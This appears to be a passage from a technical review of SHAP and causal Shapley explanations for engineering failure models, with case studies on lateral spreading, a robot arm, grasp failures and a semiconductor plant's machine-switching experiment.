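Constraints often reduce performance much less than this. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models of loan default and bankruptcy on five datasets. Constraints lowered AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, by 2.9% at most and by almost nothing on the largest datasets. AUC isn't directly comparable with the measure used for the earthquake models, but the loss should also vary between problems because, according to Koklev, constraints reduce performance only slightly when the real relationship already runs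 in the required direction, and more when it doesn't.

A large loss of accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate the rule and the data. The rule may be wrong, as Chandra and colleagues found many places where tree models broke monotonicity and the training data supported the models. In Christchurch, the physics behind the shaking rule is sound, so a missing input is a more likely cause.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, suspect that the missing input is soil type. They edited an explainable boosting machine (EBM) by hand, replacing the parts of its curves that contradicted physics, which lowered its accuracy from 80% to 75%. One site 90 m from the river experienced shaking of 0.52 g but did not spread. The original EBM gave this combination of distance and shaking a score of −3.7 and correctly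 predicted no spreading, while the edited one gave it +3.2 and wrongly predicted spreading. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's reasoning still deserves more trust, because the original's correct prediction probably rested on incorrect physics.

Adding soil data gave mixed results. In their 2024 study, Hsiao and colleagues added summaries of cone penetration tests, which measure soil by pushing a probe into the ground. Accuracy fell slightly, and the reversed effect of shaking remained. In their 2025 study, they added more detailed measurements from this kind of test, and accuracy rose from 79% to 83%.

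### Rules that a useless model can pass

A model that predicted "no spreading" everywhere, with the same probability, would satisfy all four specifications but miss every site that spread. The groundwater, distance and flat-ground rules only prevent false alarms, and the shaking rule only constrains the direction in which predictions change as shaking increases. No rule requires the model to predict spreading anywhere, even beside a river with shallow groundwater and violent shaking. An engineer would want at least one such rule for a hazard map, where a missed site may do more harm than a false alarm.

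Someone has to choose the rules and thresholds, and Kumar warns that the ones for Christchurch would need recalibrating elsewhere. The training data also include too few relevant sites to confirm some of the rules. Only four sites meet the conditions of the distance rule and only one meets those of the flat-ground rule, though none of these sites spread.

Verification also assumes that the inputs are correct. In the 2024 study, the model gave only a 16% probability of spreading to a site that had moved 0.388 m. In the waterfall plot, the recorded distance to the river, 2,104 m, contributed most to the low prediction, with a SHAP value of −1.6. Hsiao and colleagues found that this site and other nearby sites the model had missed lay along a small stream, which the distance calculation had ignored.

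SHAP also helped reveal a problem with the labels. Acceleration had unexpectedly positive SHAP values for a cluster of sites on higher ground. The images showed movement at these sites, but a separate survey had recorded minor liquefaction there with no apparent sideways movement. A solver could not have found either problem, because it checks the model against the rules and does not compare the inputs or labels with conditions at the sites.

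## A robot arm: direct effects, indirect effects and causes

In the Christchurch models, peak ground acceleration probably received credit that belonged to a site's location. How SHAP divides credit between related inputs depends on how it fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared two ways of doing this on a robot arm that pushes or pulls a lever to a target angle. The model they explained chooses the arm's next movement rather than predicting whether the task will fail. But it raises a problem that failure classifiers share, because some of its inputs physically determine others.

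The controller is a neural network with eight inputs: the angles of three joints, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs are a movement for each joint and an instruction to open or close the gripper. Remman and colleagues trained it in two simulators, ran 15 episodes on the real arm, and explained the controller's outputs at three moments: when the closed gripper pushed the lever, when the gripper grasped it, and when the arm pulled it.

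They explained each moment with KernelSHAP, which fills in unknown inputs with values from other moments, and with causal SHAP, which also lets the known inputs affect the unknown ones. Causal SHAP requires the user to supply a causal order. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the finger gap and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. In the pulling moment, the two distances made up over half of the total size of the KernelSHAP values for three of the four outputs. The joint angles largely determine where the gripper is, so Causal SHAP, which counts effects passing through other inputs, moves credit from the distances to the angles.

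Remman and colleagues conclude that the causal explanations can agree better with human intuition, since a controller can hardly move a joint well without knowing where it is. However, they had built part of that intuition into the causal order they supplied. Counterintuitively, the lever's angle had the lowest causal value overall when the robot grasped the lever, although the robot needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They think the method assigned some of the angle's credit to inputs earlier in the order.

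The software couldn't represent everything they knew about the arm either. It required a place in the order for the target angle, which affects none of the other inputs, and it let the joint angles affect the finger gap, though they say this effect doesn't necessarily exist. The comparison used three moments with no known correct answer, so it can show that the two methods differ but not which one is better.

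### Three ways to treat an input as unknown

The Shapley formula needs *v(S)*, the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. There are three common definitions of it:

- **Marginal:** fill in the unknown inputs with values from the reference data, whatever the known inputs are. In symbols, *v(S)* = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)], where *x*_S are the known values and *X*_rest are the other inputs.
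- **Conditional:** fill them in with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones, so *v(S)* = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S].
- **Causal:** fill them in with the values they would take if someone had set the known inputs by intervention, so *v(S)* = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)].

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish setting a value from observing it. A high thermometer reading is evidence that the oil in a gearbox is hot, but heating the thermometer with a flame doesn't heat the oil. The marginal and conditional options are the two ways of sharing credit between correlated inputs in the shear-wall example.

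Suppose each extra unit of load on a motor raises its temperature by 2 units, and a model adds 0.1 to the motor's risk score for each unit of temperature. The model also takes load as an input but doesn't use it. One motor's load is 1 unit above average and its temperature is 2 units above average, so its score is 0.2 above the baseline.

The marginal values are 0 for load and 0.2 for temperature, because changing the load alone, with temperatures drawn from other motors, leaves the score where it was. The causal values depend on the order in which the inputs arrive:

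| Order of arrival | Change from load | Change from temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Load, then temperature | 0.2 | 0 |
| Temperature, then load | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If load comes first, setting it 1 unit above average raises the expected temperature by 2 units and the expected score by 0.2. Learning the temperature then adds nothing to the score. If temperature comes first, it accounts for the whole 0.2 rise.

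*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) introduced this version and showed how to split each value into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when an input takes its actual value and the unknown inputs stay as they were. The indirect effect is the change in the prediction that results from the input's effect on the unknown inputs. The load's 0.1 is entirely indirect, because load affects the score only through temperature. Marginal values include only direct effects.

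The conditional values are also 0.1 each, so this example doesn't yet distinguish them from the causal values. We now add a gauge that displays the load. The model receives the gauge reading but doesn't use it.

| Treatment of unknown inputs | Load | Temperature | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Causal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A high gauge reading is evidence of a high load and therefore of a hot motor. Under the conditional method, learning any one of the three inputs raises the expected score by the full 0.2, so each input gets a third of it. Under the causal method, the gauge gets nothing, because raising its reading wouldn't increase the load on the motor.

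The causal method can only do this if someone specifies that the load moves the gauge and not the other way round, because the records don't contain this information. Heskes and colleagues worked through four causal structures that produce the same relationship between two inputs. For the motor, load and temperature would get 0.1 each if load heats the motor, or if each affects the other. If temperature drives the load, or if a hidden factor such as the production schedule raises both, load would get 0 and temperature 0.2. Neither the marginal nor the conditional values would change across the four cases.

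Causal values can also distinguish motors that have the same marginal values. Suppose a second motor is just as hot as the first, but its load is 1 unit below average. Its marginal values are again 0 for load and 0.2 for temperature, but its causal values are −0.1 and 0.3. This is because the second motor is 4 units hotter than expected for its load, whereas the first is at its expected temperature. A blocked cooling duct might explain the extra heat.

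Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern in bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 °C. The marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and they differed between the two days because 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December.

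### The dispute over marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal values correctly answer causal questions about the model. They distinguish a real property, such as a motor's temperature, from the number that someone enters into the model. Editing the number in the load column doesn't change the number in the temperature column, so intervening on some inputs leaves the others with their usual distribution, as the marginal method assumes. The method therefore doesn't require knowledge of how motors work.

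Their main example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. The conditional method gives the second input a value of 0.25 when both are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, although the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the Shapley axiom that an input which never changes the result gets zero, because the axiom concerns *v*, not the model, and under the conditional method *v* changes when the second input becomes known.

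Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations are the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake. They also ran simulations with linear models, in which marginal values had smaller errors than conditional ones. But they took an input's true contribution to be its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what the marginal method gives for a linear model, so the simulations illustrate their position but don't show which method is better.

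Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values follow from separating the model's inputs from the real properties, but they choose not to separate them. They object that marginal values leave out root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, and that people don't usually assign causes this way. A planner who sees a value of zero for the motor's load might never think of reducing it, though this would cool the motor. Raskutti and colleagues would call load functionally irrelevant to the model but causally relevant if heat damages the motor.

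*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice as a catch-22. (This is not the Kumar who verified the earthquake models.) Marginal methods run a model on impossible cases, like the walls with two contradictory ratios, and the model's outputs for these cases become part of the explanation. The robot arm has the same problem, because KernelSHAP can combine joint angles from one moment with gripper distances from another.

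Conditional methods avoid such cases but need an additional model of how the inputs vary together. They are also sensitive to duplicate inputs. In the motor example, adding the useless gauge changed no predictions, but it reduced the temperature's conditional value from 0.1 to 0.067 and raised the combined value for load and gauge from 0.1 to 0.133. Someone therefore has to decide whether the gauge counts as a separate input.

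One proposed repair, the asymmetric Shapley value, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For the motor, load would get the whole 0.2 and temperature 0. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the results depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in. Heskes and colleagues show that the values can change abruptly. Their example is a model that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, with all four input combinations equally likely. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input 0.25. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values are 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

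Kumar and colleagues conclude that fixing these problems adds complexity, including a need for causal reasoning. SHAP is popular partly because analysts can apply it to any model without knowing about the system behind it, but causal reasoning requires that knowledge.

Even with the right causal order, the values don't predict the result of a repair. Bringing the first motor's load down to average would lower its temperature by 2 units and its score by 0.2, but the causal value for load is 0.1. Cooling the motor by 2 units without changing the load would also lower the score by 0.2. Shapley values have to add up to the total rise in the score, so load and temperature can't both have a value of 0.2, even though correcting either one would remove the whole rise. An engineer can avoid this problem by using the causal model to calculate the score at average load.

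Kumar and colleagues give an even simpler example with a single input. The score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², and *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At *x* = 1, the score is 2 and the baseline is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. The score is at its maximum there, and a change in either direction would lower it, although a large positive SHAP value for a higher-than-average input might suggest raising *x* further. If *x* measured the tension in a bolt and the score measured the strength of the joint, an engineer who raised the tension because the SHAP value was positive would weaken the joint.

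### Hidden common causes

Causal Shapley values account for causal links among the inputs, but they still explain the model's prediction, so they will reproduce any misleading association with failure that the model has learned. Suppose a robot handles both dry and oily parts, and its records include the gripper's motor current but not whether each part was oily. The robot's controller raises the current when a part starts to slip.

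| Type of part | Share of all parts | Share gripped at high current | Slips at normal current | Slips at high current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oily | 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Dry | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

A high current halves the risk of a slip for both types of part. However, two thirds of the high-current grips are on oily parts. Overall, 13.7% of high-current grips end in a slip, compared with 4.0% of normal ones. A classifier that receives only the current will learn these two figures, which are correct as predictions.

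The baseline is 6.3%, so a high current has a SHAP value of about +0.073. The marginal, conditional and causal values are identical because there are no other inputs to fill in. An engineer who read this value as the harm done by a high current might turn the current down for every part, which would raise the slip rate from 6.3% to 9.6%. Turning it up for every part would lower the rate to 4.8%.

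The oil is a hidden common cause that raises both the current and the chance of a slip. Neither a better explanation method nor a more accurate classifier would reveal it. An engineer would need to suspect the oil, then measure it or test the effect of current by experiment.

### Symptoms among the inputs

Some inputs are consequences of the failure. When a gripper drops a part, for example, its fingers close and the gap between them shrinks. A classifier given the width of this gap can recognize dropped parts almost perfectly, and SHAP will correctly attribute its predictions largely to the gap. But holding the fingers apart would not have prevented the drop.

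In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated the effect of such a symptom. The data had 10,000 rows and eight inputs with known causal links, all strongly correlated with the outcome. One input was a symptom, equal to half the outcome plus a little noise. Another, X, was a true cause that raised the outcome by 2 per unit through an intermediate variable. When a random forest used all eight inputs, SHAP attributed nearly all of its predictions to the symptom and almost none to X.

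Even after Vowels removed the symptom, the forest's highest SHAP values went to the intermediate variable and to a variable that affects the outcome only through X, although the outcome had another direct cause. A neural network's SHAP values did identify the two direct causes. X became important to the network only when Vowels also removed the intermediate variable, just as the blocked coolant line matters to a prediction only if tool wear is not measured.

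In a second dataset, eight independent inputs each had the same effect on the outcome, and all the methods rated them about equally. Vowels therefore attributes the errors to the interaction between prediction and causal structure rather than to SHAP itself. For early research, Vowels suggests measuring each variable's association with the outcome separately, or using causal discovery, which infers possible causal diagrams from data.

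Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a change to a model's input does reveal a cause. They consider the average change in a prediction when one input goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. This average is non-zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, if these conditions hold:

- There are no hidden variables.
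- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.
- The model's probabilities match those in the data exactly.
- The statistical independences in the data match those implied by the causal diagram, so that no two effects happen to cancel.

An engineer can often check the second condition by asking when each reading was taken. The first is much harder to satisfy. Cheng and colleagues show that the result still partly holds if every hidden direct cause has an observed stand-in among the inputs, though some inputs may then look like causes when they are not. In the gripper example, the current stands in for the oil. This may be enough for judging whether a classifier relies on something sensible, but the engineer cannot remove oil by adjusting the current. If a hidden direct cause has no stand-in, Cheng and colleagues consider a causal interpretation impossible.

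The test also covers only direct causes. In the motor example, load would fail the test because it acts through temperature, even though reducing the load might be the easiest repair.

Researchers often overlook such conditions. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data and not just about the model (*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, 2024). They then tested both methods on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs. The explanations often got the sign or the ranking of the true effects wrong, even when the inputs were independent and the model was accurate. The problem grew with the number of inputs.

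Some of this mismatch arises because SHAP measures a difference from the average, not a slope, as with the width of the concrete column in fire. Ragodos and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its average. For the motor's temperature, 0.2/2 gives 0.1, the weight the model uses. The correction becomes unstable when an input is close to its average, and they found that it reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. They advise using explanations to propose hypotheses and testing those separately, for example with a factorial experiment, which tries several changes in planned combinations.

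### Causal diagrams and do-SHAP

A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, lets an analyst calculate how an intervention would affect the real outcome, not just the model's prediction. Do-SHAP applies the Shapley formula to such calculations. For a set *S* of known inputs, *v(S)* is the expected outcome if someone set those inputs to their observed values.

Suppose the factory starts recording which parts are oily, and the diagram has arrows from oil to current, from oil to slips, and from current to slips. If the current were high for every part, the slip rate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. This is below the actual rate of 6.3%, so if current is the only input in the calculation, its do-SHAP value is about −0.015, which now has the right sign. If the factory doesn't record the oil, it cannot determine the effect of current on slips from its records.

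The analyst also has to choose whether to explain the model's prediction or the outcome itself, since do-SHAP can do either (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*). Applied to the classifier that receives only the current, do-SHAP would still give +0.073.

Earlier versions of do-SHAP needed a separate formula for each set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with every added input. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model, in which each variable has a function that calculates it from its direct causes and random noise. To simulate an intervention on the load, the software replaces the load's function with a fixed number and recalculates everything that depends on the load. If the data and diagram cannot determine a required effect, the calculation should stop with an error.

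They also reduced the number of calculations. Once the software has set the motor's temperature, setting the load as well cannot change the risk, so the two sets of inputs have the same *v*, which needs to be calculated only once. In large diagrams with a tenth of the possible arrows, this cut the number of calculations by about 90%. It doesn't help if every input is a direct cause of the outcome. For a simulated system with 100 inputs, training took 16 seconds, and explaining one case took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes without the shortcut or any stored results.

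Parafita and colleagues tested their method's accuracy on simulated data with known do-SHAP values, repeating the experiment 30 times. The causal models that fitted the data best gave the most accurate values, and a linear one was less accurate. Marginal SHAP values were clearly different from the true do-SHAP values, as expected, because they measure something else. The causal models all had the correct diagram, so the results don't show how much a wrong arrow would reduce accuracy. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to such errors.

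SHAP values also don't explain the gap between a part's expected outcome and what happened to it. If a dry part slips from a high-current grip, the known inputs explain only why its risk was 1%. Its SHAP values add up to the difference between that 1% and the average risk, and the remaining 99 percentage points are due to chance or to causes outside the diagram.

Structural members, such as the slab-column joints in the study that adds causal analysis to SHAP, suit causal diagrams fairly well. Researchers fix a specimen's dimensions and materials before they load it, so these inputs cannot be symptoms of the failure. A diagram for tests pooled from several laboratories should still include the laboratory as a possible common cause.

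### Failed grasps and repeated trials

Engineers can also investigate a robot's failure by having it repeat the same task many times. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that first chooses how to grip an object and then plans the rest of the movement. Its failure classifier gives each failed run a probability for each of three failure modes: the robot gripped the object in a place unsuitable for the task, the grip was unstable, or the later movement was at fault.

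The training labels came from repeated trials. Xu and colleagues kept a grasp fixed and ran the rest of the task several times, changing only the random seed or adding small disturbances. They labelled the run as an unsuitable grasp if there was clear evidence of one, such as the gripper blocking the part of a tool that the task needed. Otherwise the label depended on the success rate with that grasp:

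- **80% or more:** the task was usually possible with this grasp, so they blamed the remaining failures on the later movement.
- **20% or less:** they blamed an unstable grip if there were also signs of instability, such as a dropped object.
- **In between:** they discarded the run or gave it an uncertain label.

Fixing the grasp is an intervention, so these labels are closer to evidence about causes than a SHAP value is, but they can still be wrong. If 17 of 20 runs with one grasp succeed, the rule attributes the three failures to the later movement, even if the object slipped by chance in one of them. A clumsy movement can also shake an object out of a good grip. Xu and colleagues say the labels are "not intended as ground-truth causal annotations" but are meant to direct further training.

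Xu and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy against the same kind of labels, which tests whether it learned the rule, not whether the rule finds the true cause. A more useful test is whether acting on the diagnoses makes the robot succeed more often. The system uses failures it attributes to the grasp to improve the choice of grasps, and failures it attributes to the movement to improve the movement. They compared this with improving both parts without diagnosis, using five learning methods on eight simulated tasks. Without diagnosis, the change in average success rate ranged from a fall of 8.1 percentage points to a rise of 23.9, depending on the learning method. With diagnosis, success rose for all five methods, by 7.9 to 54.1 points, and each method did better than without diagnosis.

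On a real arm, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 11.2% to 76.8%, with 50 trials per task. This comparison is less informative about the diagnoses because the complete system also chose grasps differently from the original.

Applying SHAP to this classifier would raise the problem of symptoms again. The classifier's inputs include whether the object slipped, how long the grip lasted and whether the arm hit anything. Slips are also part of the rule that defines an unstable grip, so a slip would probably have a large SHAP value for that failure mode. The explanation would be faithful to the classifier but mostly repeat the definition of the label. To choose the next grasp, the robot needs information available before it lifts the object. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a separate predictor that estimates the risk of instability from features of the proposed grasp.

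## A semiconductor plant: changes chosen with SHAP and tested by experiment

A chip factory can test a suspected cause by running the same job with one thing changed. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used SHAP to choose two changes at a plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, and the plant then tried them on real products.

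The plant belonged to Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes chips for power transmission, trains and electrical drives. Thin slices of silicon, called wafers, go through 200 processes in batches of 25. The factory then cuts each wafer into 62 chips, tests every chip electrically and scraps those that fail. Senoner and colleagues had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measured parameters such as gas flow, pressure and the number of particles on a wafer.

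Their model predicts a batch's yield, the share of its chips that pass the test. It is similar to a failure classifier, but it predicts how many chips will fail instead of whether a particular one will. The company kept the true yields secret by rescaling them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average score was 82.1, and about half the batches scored above 85.5.

The model, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, was trained on 957 batches and tested on the other 240. Its average error on the test batches was 6.2 units, compared with 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. Measured by squared error, it explained about 46% of the variance in yield between batches, so SHAP could not explain the rest.

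### From 200 processes to two machines

An engineer cannot act on a ranking of 3,614 parameters, so Senoner and colleagues worked in two steps. They first ranked the processes, using a measure they call process importance:

$$\Theta_k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\phi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

Here *φ* is the SHAP value of parameter *j* for batch *i*, *M* is the number of batches, and *P*ₖ is the set of parameters in process *k*. They averaged each parameter's absolute SHAP values across batches, then summed these means within each process.

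The importance was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes. Process 25 had the highest importance, 4.18, followed by process 166 with 2.30. Process 25 is an implantation step, which puts impurities into the silicon to change its conductivity. Process 166 is an etching step, which removes material from selected areas. Senoner and colleagues chose these two processes because the company had agreed to test only two changes.

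They used absolute values so that opposite effects within a process would not cancel. But if one reading adds 3 units to a batch's prediction and another from the same process subtracts 3, the process has an importance of 6 for that batch despite having no net effect on the prediction. Processes with many measurements, such as process 166 with 173, may therefore rank too high.

The second step was to choose an action. The parameters in both processes were measurements that nobody could set directly, but the plant's engineers thought they might depend on which machine did the work, so the possible actions were choices of machine. For each machine, Senoner and colleagues added up the SHAP values for that process in each batch the machine had handled, this time keeping the signs, and averaged the totals.

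| Process | Machine | Average SHAP value (units of yield) |
|---|---|---|
| 25, implantation | QI613 | −13.40 |
| | QI614 | −11.42 |
| | QI615 (chosen) | +2.40 |
| 166, etching | QP211 | −0.86 |
| | QP212 (chosen) | +1.57 |
| | QP232 | −12.54 |
| | QP233 | −13.48 |

Senoner and colleagues ran a statistical test on SHAP values and found significant differences between the machines. They call this strong evidence that the machines perform differently, but a test on SHAP values shows only that the model's predictions differ by machine.

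Switching machines was better than adjusting the top-ranked parameters, even if the engineers could have adjusted them. If a machine both gives unusual readings and damages chips, it is a hidden common cause, like the oil on the gripped parts, and correcting the readings would not prevent the damage.

### The 2 × 2 experiment

The Lenzburg plant tested the two changes in a factorial experiment with four groups, one for each combination. It took a new batch of 24 wafers and gave each group six, enough for 372 chips. The wafers went through identical machines in all other processes.

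The table compares the measured yields with a rough forecast from the SHAP values. The forecast is the average yield of 82.1 plus the average SHAP values of the two machines.

| Group | Process 25 | Process 166 | Forecast from SHAP | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no change | QI613 | QP233 | 55.2 | 38.2 |
| 2: process 25 changed | QI615 | QP233 | 71.0 | 50.6 |
| 3: process 166 changed | QI613 | QP212 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
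| 4: both changed | QI615 | QP212 | 86.1 | 86.0 |

The forecast for the best route is almost exactly right, and the direction of both changes is correct. But judging by the SHAP values, the two changes would produce similar gains, 15.8 units for process 25 and 15.05 for process 166. The measured gains were 12.4 and 47.5. Process 166 ranked second but produced nearly four times the gain of process 25, and once it had changed, changing process 25 as well added only 0.3.

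Senoner and colleagues attribute the ranking to how often the plant used each machine. The worst machines in process 25 handled more batches than the worst machines in process 166, so process 25 accounted for more of the variation in past yields.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a bad machine lowers the yield by 15 units and handles a share *p* of the batches. Its batches then differ from the average by −15(1 − *p*) and all the others by +15*p*, so the mean absolute difference is 30*p*(1 − *p*). That is 4.0 if the machine handles 16% of the batches and 2.2 if it handles 8%, close to the published 4.18 and 2.30. Process importance is therefore useful for finding where a factory has been losing the most chips, but it does not measure how much a particular wafer would gain from a different machine.

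Usage doesn't explain the second discrepancy, though. The gap between two machines' average SHAP values should not depend much on how often the plant used them, and those gaps were nearly equal.

Compared with Group 4, the bad implantation machine alone lowered yield by 0.3 units and the bad etching machine alone by 35.4, a total of 35.7, but together they lowered it by 47.8. Senoner and colleagues say the two effects don't add up because a damaged chip cannot be restored. But if the two machines damaged chips separately, their combined loss could not exceed the sum of their separate losses, because some chips would be hit twice. Either the machines do extra harm in combination, or the difference is due to chance. Senoner and colleagues report one yield per group without an interval, and six wafers from a single batch are too few to tell which.

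After seeing the results, the plant's experts proposed physical causes: QI613 and QI614 tend to shed particles that make chips fail, and one type of etching machine has a loading mechanism that scratches wafers at four positions. A machine that sheds particles only occasionally could have a poor record over hundreds of batches and still do little damage to one experimental batch. That would explain the 0.3, but the plant would need to repeat the experiment on several batches to test this.

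A factorial experiment can also test the attributions, because it measures the outcome for every combination of changes, which the Shapley formula needs. Starting from Group 1, changing process 25 gains 12.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, an average of 6.35. Changing process 166 gains 47.5 if it comes first and 35.4 if it comes second, an average of 41.45. The averages add up to the full 47.8. By this calculation, process 166 accounts for over six times as much of the difference between the worst and best routes as process 25, whereas the model's SHAP values for the two were about equal.

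The SHAP values supplied two hypotheses, and the experiment established that changing machines raises the yield. Senoner and colleagues state that their method "makes inferences based on correlations" and that only an experiment can confirm an improvement. Hypotheses of this quality are still valuable in a factory with 200 processes, because testing two machines per process in every combination would take over a million groups for just 20 processes.

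The method also can't suggest anything the factory has never tried. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the same wrong temperature. The model has no data from other temperatures, so engineers would have to vary the temperature on purpose.

### What the published improvements compare

The study's headline result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, the share of chips scrapped. That figure compares Group 4 with the average of the 1,197 earlier batches, not with Group 1.

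The percentage lets us estimate what the rescaled yields mean. Group 4 scored 3.9 units above the earlier average. If that is 21.7% of the average loss, the loss was about 18 units, so a batch with no scrap would score about 100. On this scale, Group 1 lost about 62 units and Group 4 lost 14. Changing both machines therefore cut the loss by about 77% compared with the control group. This agrees with the ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, in which Netland says the control group's error rate was four times higher.

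Neither figure is a good estimate of what the plant would gain. The 77% comes from a controlled comparison, but it compares the worst machines with the best, and most batches had not gone through the worst ones. The 21.7% uses a more realistic starting point, but it compares a quarter of one new batch with years of old batches. Group 4's score of 86.0 is about what the median batch had already achieved, and yields typically varied by 12.3 units from batch to batch, so ordinary variation could have produced a difference of 3.9 units.

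The company then applied the method to a different chip, whose low yield nobody had been able to explain. The model ranked two etching processes highest, and the engineers made a change in each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than in February to June. The comparison covered thousands of chips a day, so sampling error is not a concern, but the plant had no control group, and anything else that changed that summer may have contributed to the fall. The company had also picked this chip because its yield was low, and an unusually bad period often improves on its own. That alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large, but how much of it came from the two changes is uncertain.

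The introduction to the ETH Board's article says that the reduction of over 50% happened "in one experiment", but the article later correctly attributes it to the other product. Senoner has since co-founded EthonAI to sell this kind of analysis. Siemens' *EthonAI Industrial AI Platform* advertises its software with the slogan "Causality, not Correlation", a stronger claim than the 2022 study makes for its method.

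### Could a simpler method have found the machines?

Senoner and colleagues compared their method with several others. Only one of the 3,614 parameters had a correlation with yield above 0.25, and it belonged to process 25. A lasso, a linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero, kept only that parameter, so it would have missed process 166, which produced most of the gain. Adding squared terms and interactions to the lasso didn't help, and for the second chip it kept no parameters. A single decision tree did not show that QP233 was harmful. A random forest, which was about as accurate as the gradient-boosted model, led to the same two processes and the same machines.

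This is good evidence that an analyst starting from the measurements needed a flexible model. But the plant eventually acted by choosing between machines, and it knew which machine had processed each batch, so an analyst could have calculated the average yield for every machine in every process. If QP232 and QP233 handled about 8% of the batches, their average yield would have a standard error of about 1.3 units, and a shortfall of 15 units would stand out even among several hundred machines. Senoner and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the discovery depended on SHAP.

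Nor did any group of engineers look for improvements without SHAP. The company confirmed that its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not detected the two etching processes behind the second chip's losses. That suggests the method was useful, but engineers who are told to look hard at one product for several weeks may find things that routine monitoring misses. (The same researchers later ran a randomized comparison of people with and without explanations, in the inspection of electronic products.)

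### Objections from chip researchers

In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues at IBM (2025) criticize several studies, including the Lenzburg one, for treating SHAP as a ready-made tool. They object that the Shapley formula averages over combinations of steps that no wafer could go through, such as forming a pattern without etching. They also object that the usual baseline, an average over all wafers, ignores that wafers travel in lots and share their history.

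Their alternative reveals the measurements only in the order the factory takes them. Each measurement's score is the change in predicted risk when it is revealed, with later measurements filled in from wafers that shared many of the same steps. Assuming process 25 comes before process 166, the method would use only that order in the Lenzburg experiment, giving 12.4 units to process 25 and 35.4 to process 166. The scores still add up, but the later step gets the credit for any joint effect.

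Miyaguchi and colleagues tried the method on an actual failure classifier, which labelled 572 wafers from a research plant in Albany, New York, as good or bad. The data had 23,498 measurements per wafer, 94% of them missing. Filling the gaps from related wafers let the classifier catch 80% of the bad wafers, up from 75%. For some wafers, the predicted risk jumped at particular steps. Miyaguchi and colleagues suggest these steps could be root causes, but they did not change any of them to check.

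Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, instead compare estimates of the best result a wafer could achieve just before a step and just after it, assuming the best possible route from then on. If the lowest achievable defect density rises from 10 to 15 during a step, that step is responsible for the increase of 5. This removes the arbitrary baseline, but the analyst now has to trust a model's estimates for routes that few wafers have taken.

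The objection about baselines applies less directly to Lenzburg than to some other studies, because TreeSHAP averages over the branches of the trees and doesn't insert one average wafer. The objection about impossible routes is harder to dismiss. Both are reasons to expect worse hypotheses from SHAP, but a plant that tests each hypothesis will find the bad ones, though it will use up some wafers doing so. Idé and Miyaguchi explain that plants can't rely on experiments alone because a process still in development usually has far too many adjustable parameters to vary them all systematically.

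### Later tests in injection moulding

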